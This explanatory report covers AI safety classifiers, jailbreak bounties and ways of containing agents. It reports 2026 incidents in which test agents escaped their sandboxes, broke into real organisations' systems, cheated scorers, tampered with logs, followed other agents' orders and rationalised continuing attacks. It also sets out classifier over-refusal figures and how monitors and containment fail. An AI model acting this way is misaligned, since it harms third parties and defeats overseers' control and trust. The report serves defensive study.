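Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end would hold up every reply. After every token, the 2025 output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the prediction score passes a threshold. To train the classifier, Sharma and colleagues add up its prediction errors at every point of an example, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early. During training, they gradually replace the current score with the highest score so far. This matches real use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

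Anthropic tested two systems in that paper. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that got answers to all ten test questions. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of the 113 reports contained a technique that did this, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's. One report had seemed to succeed, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

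The second system covered chemical weapons. It had a much longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and classifiers that needed less computing power. Anthropic tested it with about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, the jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with safety training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

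In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the model to answer eight such questions. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

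Simon Willison criticised the earlier bounty for counting only a universal jailbreak as success. He thought a technique that worked on some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic set the stricter goal because a beginner trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues' best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If that meant a 60% chance of success at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten would be 0.6%. But someone who already knows most of the process may need help with only one step, and a partial jailbreak is enough for that. Willison therefore has a point, although the paper does report partial results. Nine reports contained substantive answers to more than six questions at the lower standard of detail, but many of these answers scored well because they were long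 or because the question had become harmless.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the question. Both attacks exploited the use of one classifier to read requests and another to read answers. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in three stages.

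They first replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was safer but cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. Exchanges flagged by the cheaper classifier go to the better one instead of being refused, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic first and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then combines both scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

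| System | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found no universal jailbreak and one "serious break", defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model.

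The reduction in computing is the firmest result. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks, so the single break found is encouraging but could be luck. Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak of the version with two classifiers and no probe, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. AISI's automated attack later got past Anthropic's filters too.

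Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase measured in one sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair refused 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

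### Later review of logs

Developers can use logs to detect attacks that, like AISI's, take a great many queries. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic through other companies' platforms. It searches this data for new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and harmless requests that the filters wrongly blocked. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data, logs each time a person views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

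In its write-up of the 2025 challenge, Anthropic gave a simple example of such a review, in which staff could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness. Neither account explains how the analysis works, so another developer could copy the policy but would have to work out the detection methods itself.

### Fable 5's use categories and safety margin

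Developers have to decide what a classifier should block, and in cybersecurity the same work often serves both attack and defence. Anthropic published four categories of use for Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
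| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Most of the low-risk category falls inside the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Classifiers can't judge every request exactly, so if Anthropic set the threshold right at the edge of the dangerous category, a slight underestimate of risk would let a dangerous request through. With a lower threshold, only requests that look clearly safe get an answer, and a dangerous request disguised to look slightly more innocent is usually still blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

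When these classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions. The fallback applied to most questions about biology and chemistry, because Anthropic was no longer confident that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough. It makes a wide margin easier to justify, since a student wrongly blocked while writing an essay on enzymes still gets help.

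The line between high and low risk moves because it depends on what other models can do. By autumn, several rivals may be able to find a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find in June. Fable 5.1 already allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. According to its system card, the new model has a wide safety margin because of its greater cyber skills, but produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch. The card defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier is not meant to block. A reader comparing the two models needs to know whether deliberate blocks inside the margin count, because blocking a harmless request affects the customer in the same way whether or not Anthropic intended it.

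### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very accurate filter mostly blocks innocent people if attackers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The filter would block 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

- It blocks 95 harmful requests and misses 5.
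- It also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests (0.05% of 9,999,900).
- Of roughly 5,095 blocks, 95 are correct, which is under 2%.

A developer that banned everyone whose request set off this filter would therefore ban about 50 innocent users for each attacker, assuming one request per person. It makes more sense to investigate further after a block, for instance by checking whether the same account keeps setting off the filter.

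The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, about two out of three of the same filter's blocks would be correct. The developer can estimate how many requests are harmful from its logs, but outsiders usually cannot, so they can't work out from a published false-alarm rate how many of the blocks were justified.

### What stays unpublished

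| Layer | Method published in detail | Weights or code released | Described only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access checks | – | – | Anthropic's verification programmes |
| Input and output classifiers | Anthropic | Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard) | OpenAI's two-step filter |
| Safety training | OpenAI | – | – |
| Activation probes | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, as pseudocode for two designs | – |
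| Log review | – | – | Anthropic's 30-day retention |

Anthropic's papers contain enough for another developer to build a similar system. They include the training formulas, the weights for combining the two scores and the constitutions that Sharma and colleagues used in their research, although that team left out other details to protect the system. Anthropic has not released the training data, the thresholds in its live products or the exact rules behind Fable 5's classifiers. The four categories show what those classifiers are for, but Anthropic says their behaviour may change as the company learns from real use.

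Developers have good reason to withhold some of this, because an attacker with the weights and the threshold could test millions of variations on a private computer, where no developer would notice the failed attempts. The makers of open guard models accept this risk, and in return anyone can measure how well those models work. A company that uses one may still keep its policy and threshold private.

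Because of this secrecy, outsiders also have to take most of the figures for live products on trust. They cannot rerun Anthropic's tests on the same examples, and without its traffic they cannot confirm that the final system refuses 0.05% of it. They also cannot tell whether Anthropic meant the safety margin to cover a request that was blocked. They can send their own questions and count the refusals, as in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which put harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the control. The paper includes a warning that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the same questions may give different results later. Customers who depend on such a measurement would have to repeat it regularly, and developers could make their figures easier to trust by announcing each change to the filter.

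## Published methods for containing agents, and reports on failures

Developers have published a good deal about containing agents and about filtering what models read and write. In 2026, several reported that their agents had got into real organisations' systems during tests.

### Seven layers of containment

A company that asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program can put as many as seven layers between the agent and everything else.

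| Layer | For the billing agent | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | It works on a virtual machine that the company deletes afterwards | Damage to the computer underneath | Anything the machine can reach over the network |
| File limits | It can open the billing code and no other folder | Reading passwords, changing other programs | Misuse of the files it needs |
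| Outbound allow-list | It can contact the company's code store and no other address | Leaks to outsiders, attacks on them | Misuse of the permitted address |
| Short-lived credentials | Its key opens one code store and expires in an hour | Use of the key later or elsewhere | Misuse within the hour |
| Human approval | An engineer must agree before the new code goes live | Single actions with serious effects | Approval out of habit |
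| Action monitoring | A second model reads its commands as it works | Steps that look harmless one by one | Steps the monitor misjudges |
| Shutdown | Software halts the agent after an alert | Further damage | Damage before the alert |

Limits on an agent's access to the machine, files, network and credentials work even when nobody is monitoring it. Approval, monitoring and shutdown depend on a person or model judging the agent's actions correctly and in time.

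Developers of coding agents have released some of these layers as software. In October 2025 Anthropic published the code of the sandbox it had built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The tool uses isolation features built into Linux and macOS to restrict which folders an agent can use. It sends network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against an allow-list. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary. Without network limits, an agent that has followed a hidden instruction can send out whatever it is allowed to read. The file limits also protect the network limits, since an agent may otherwise be able to tamper with the files that enforce them.

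Anthropic also reported that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Fewer requests help safety as well as convenience, because people who have to approve dozens of harmless commands stop reading them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is also open source. By default it can write only in the project's folder and has no network access, and it asks the user before going beyond those limits. Google's Gemini CLI launched with similar sandboxing, but the user had to turn it on. Once on, its default setting on a Mac restricted file writes but left the network open. By Anthropic's argument, an agent on that setting could still leak any file it could read.

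The best way to protect credentials is never to give them to the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent holds only a limited pass to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each request to the user's code repository and then adds the real key.

Monitoring can cover a whole session as well as single commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model took unwanted actions that the usual tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. It then added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low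 severity.

### CaMeL

David C advised relying on fixed rules outside the model to deal with prompt injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built on that principle. CaMeL extends Simon Willison's earlier idea of using one model for the user's instructions and another for untrusted text.

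Suppose a user writes, "Pay the plumber's latest invoice; it's in my email." An ordinary agent reads the email and decides what to do next, so a hidden sentence in the email can change its plan. CaMeL handles the request differently:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
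2. A quarantined model reads the email and fills in the amount and the account number. It has no tools, so it cannot send or pay anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. A policy might forbid a payment to an account number taken from an email unless the user confirms it.

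An instruction in the email to forward the user's inbox does not change the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the email. A false account number in the email could still reach the payment step, so CaMeL needs the labels and policies as well as the two models.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL typically used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended system. The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. An attacker who rewords the hidden text, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, still can't add a step to the program.

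The guarantee covers only actions, and it holds only to the extent that the policies are correct. An injected sentence can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the user may believe. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if they require confirmation too often, the user will start approving requests without reading them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much easier to apply. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

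- it processes input that could come from an attacker;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in any session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and make changes or communicate externally. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, sees the whole inbox and sends replies does all three. Its designer could make it wait for approval before sending, or let it read messages only from known senders. If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent, or some other reliable check on it.

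Willison liked the rule but objected that two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Meta then changed the description of the pairs in its diagram from safe to lower risk. The rule helps identify designs that are clearly too dangerous, but a design that passes still needs the other layers.

CaMeL and the Rule of Two defend against an outsider who plants instructions. In the failures OpenAI and Anthropic described in most detail in 2026, the agents were trying to complete a test their developer had given them, and no outsider had planted instructions.

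### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym exercises to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox to contain the models. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

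OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
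- On 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. OpenAI largely agrees in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend, because staff let the test continue even though monitoring had worked and they knew which test was responsible.

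The test itself also made rule-breaking more likely. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join these discussions. OpenAI had wanted persistent agents, but persistence on exercises they could not solve could lead them to break the rules.

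Agents also took instructions from one another. One agent doubted that it had permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, but went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. This is close to prompt injection, since text from a party with no authority changed what the agent did. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such messages. (Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.)

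### What OpenAI changed

The fixes in OpenAI's report add several independent layers of protection, so that a single failure should no longer break containment. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines. Two sets of network controls, one in the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, limit what those machines can reach. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents use, because a service with wider access than the agent can give it a way around its limits.

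Monitoring had not covered the tests in which the attack began, but it now covers all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have had to rule out a real problem before letting the June run continue.

These measures require more computing and have delayed work on new models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its August post on the new safeguards, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, remained paused until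 it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI published more about the monitoring system on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how it works:

1. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity that passes, to find out what the probes miss.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and OpenAI's internal Codex traffic skip the probes and start here.
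3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent examines the available transcripts, reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.
4. People receive an alert when the case may need them to intervene.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a live case in September is better evidence because OpenAI had tuned its monitors on what it learned from the July incident. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the network limits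 had still failed two months after the attack. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

### The independent report

OpenAI also let two outside organisations study how the agents had behaved: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym exercise. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. noze's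 *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says that a main reason was to look for solutions, but also that most agents already had the right answer and kept going because they thought the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved these agents' results.

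According to noze, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, but OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if they cover different records. An investigator who has only transcripts should still check them against network logs before relying on them.

METR had limited access. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices. In the statement that beSpacific reposted, METR says that the text notes everything OpenAI redacted that was important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI had defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators mostly kept to it, so most of what the public knows about the missed warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

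The Decoder reported that in late July METR asked developers to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR said independent researchers should ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check its own cyber tests, starting two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests had left the connection open.

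The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
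- An internal research model broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developer intends). It withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 session with clearer signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

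The correction changes what repair is needed. Closing the open connection would have been enough if it had been the whole cause, but a model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue also needs a monitor it cannot persuade. Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the reasoning. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

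The first search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed more closely, and the search found no other case as serious. METR is now investigating all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It has access to transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information, which is far more access than it had at OpenAI.

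### Repairs at Anthropic and its testers

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of containment, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some risky tests live but usually only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to get out of its environment or has unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

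Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and used its own unreleased models to look for weaknesses in that isolation. It paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. A check of recent internal tests found several configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to a breach of outside systems.

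The most reusable part of the post is a set of rules for outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model's access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Before testing begins, the model itself tries to find a way out, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
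- The tester confirms that each exercise has a solution.
- The prompt says what is in scope, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- A live monitor that knows the scope ends any run that goes beyond it and alerts a person.

Most of these rules address failures that happened in 2026. For example, the rule about solutions would have removed many of the exercises that OpenAI's agents discussed. The rule about instructions matters because Claude had been given false information about its network and had not been told to stay off it. Anthropic says it follows these rules and requires every tester that runs cyber tests on its own systems to do the same.

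### One contractor, several developers

The contractor in Anthropic's case was Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models. Anthropic named it in July in connection with the first three incidents, and said in September that the same partner had built the tests in all four. Meta named Irregular in a statement in August, and Google named it in September when confirming an incident of its own. OpenAI itself ran the test environment where the attack on Hugging Face began. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has described other incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate.

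So at least three developers had a containment failure connected with the same firm. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect rival developers at the same time, though this does not prove that the three failures had a single shared fault. When one developer learns of a failure at a contractor, the contractor's other clients need to know about it too.

There is little sign that anyone shared such warnings privately. Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and published on 30 July, so Irregular could have warned other clients in the three days between, but there is no public record of whether it did. In its post, Anthropic urges other developers to carry out similar reviews but doesn't mention notifying them earlier, through the Frontier Model Forum or otherwise.

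### How long disclosure took

The table lists the incidents whose dates are known.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI agent opens files in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government learned on 10 September | 84 days to that notice |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | 30 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
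| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | September | About 8 months |
| Google incident | May | About 19 September, after a press report | About 4 months |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet in training | 20 September | By 25 September | At most 5 days |

The last row's dates come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

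A victim can disclose an attack before the developer knows its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, and connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

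In two of these cases, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incidents. OpenAI went public a day after making the connection. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, told the organisations it could reach on 27 July and published on 30 July. A rule requiring publication within a week of discovery would have changed little in either case, whereas live monitoring might have saved months. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic on this point, saying that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account supports the criticism, since the company began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

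Google's four-month gap is harder to judge because it could reflect either slow detection or a decision not to publish. Developers should report the date they discovered an incident as well as the date it happened, so that readers can tell the difference.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for applying them to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts.

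The first is alignment training. Developers should have both AI agents and people check training tasks for flaws, so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment, but they should not see the model's reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing from the monitors, which depend on that reasoning.

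The second part is containment. The developer should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the sandbox, the systems around it and every service the model could access, and then fix the weaknesses found. This tests the sandbox against an attacker as capable as the model it has to contain. The attacks are themselves risky, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first.

The third part of the guidelines, on monitoring, recommends live detection that misses as little as possible, with alerts that reach an on-call person and automatically pause the affected run. It also recommends storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them later, which would help with the kind of spoofing METR reported.

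OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, so a developer could follow them fully and still have no argument that the finished model is safe for its own staff to use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says responsible developers should currently train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's training now runs in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on clusters cut off from the internet, while teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out.

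No joint standard for containment appears to have followed in the last months of 2026. The closest to one are OpenAI's guidelines, Anthropic's rules for testers and an open-source platform for containing agents that Nvidia released on 28 September. OpenAI and Anthropic already agree on much of what a standard would contain: no internet access by default, isolation that does not depend on one control, live monitoring with the power to stop a run, and tests in which the developer's own models attack the sandbox. To write a joint standard, they would have to agree on how to handle tests that need the internet. Anthropic still allows these case by case, if it can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its declared scope. AISI's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before it took the unauthorised actions that the institute reported on 4 August. A closed network would have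 prevented that incident, but the test could not have gone ahead as designed.

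## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

How fast a developer should fix a new jailbreak, whom it should tell and how long it should keep quiet all depend on how serious the jailbreak is. If the jailbreak gets a model to write insults, staff can fix it in the next routine update, and the finder can post it online the same day with little harm. If it gets the model to write working attacks on hospital software, the developer will want staff to start on a fix that night. The developer may also want to warn rivals whose models could have the same weakness, and ask the finder to keep the jailbreak secret for months.

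Developers receive too many reports to treat every one as an emergency. Anthropic's first bounty on its classifiers brought in 113, and the supply is unlikely to run out. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. (Such a proof does not tell a developer how hard the remaining attacks are to find.)

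For nearly two decades, software companies have rated flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, which vendors, security teams and regulators all use. AI developers had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a finding that Anthropic called minor. Within five months, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had each proposed a rating system.

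### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely "Informational" up to CJS-4 for critical ones, with low, medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

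- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
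- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns knowledge of how to handle language models. A jailbreak might produce attack code that impresses professionals but work only for an expert in prompting. Another might work for anyone who can paste text but produce only what a beginner could find in a textbook. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain score. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker needs the expertise to tell which three.

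Staff score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop, and the finding is CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise they add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
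- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another one that is still open.

Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests a reason for adding the scores. Suppose that the risk is roughly the capability gain (*G*) multiplied by the breadth (*B*), the ease of weaponization (*W*) and the discoverability (*D*). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

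log(*G* × *B* × *W* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *W* + log *D*.

If each extra point means several times as much of the underlying quantity, adding points is like multiplying those quantities. This also explains why zero gain needs its own rule. If *G* is zero, the product is zero, but a simple sum could still give a useless jailbreak points for being easy and famous. On the other three axes, a score of 0 has to mean "very little", because a narrow or secret jailbreak can still do harm.

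### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging component. It let attackers run commands on other people's servers and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times to find this vulnerability.

Anthropic assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and very valuable, so it rates as more severe. Today the vulnerability is well known and every scanner detects it, so a jailbroken model that finds it gives the attacker no capability gain, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating changes because the tools available to attackers have changed, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

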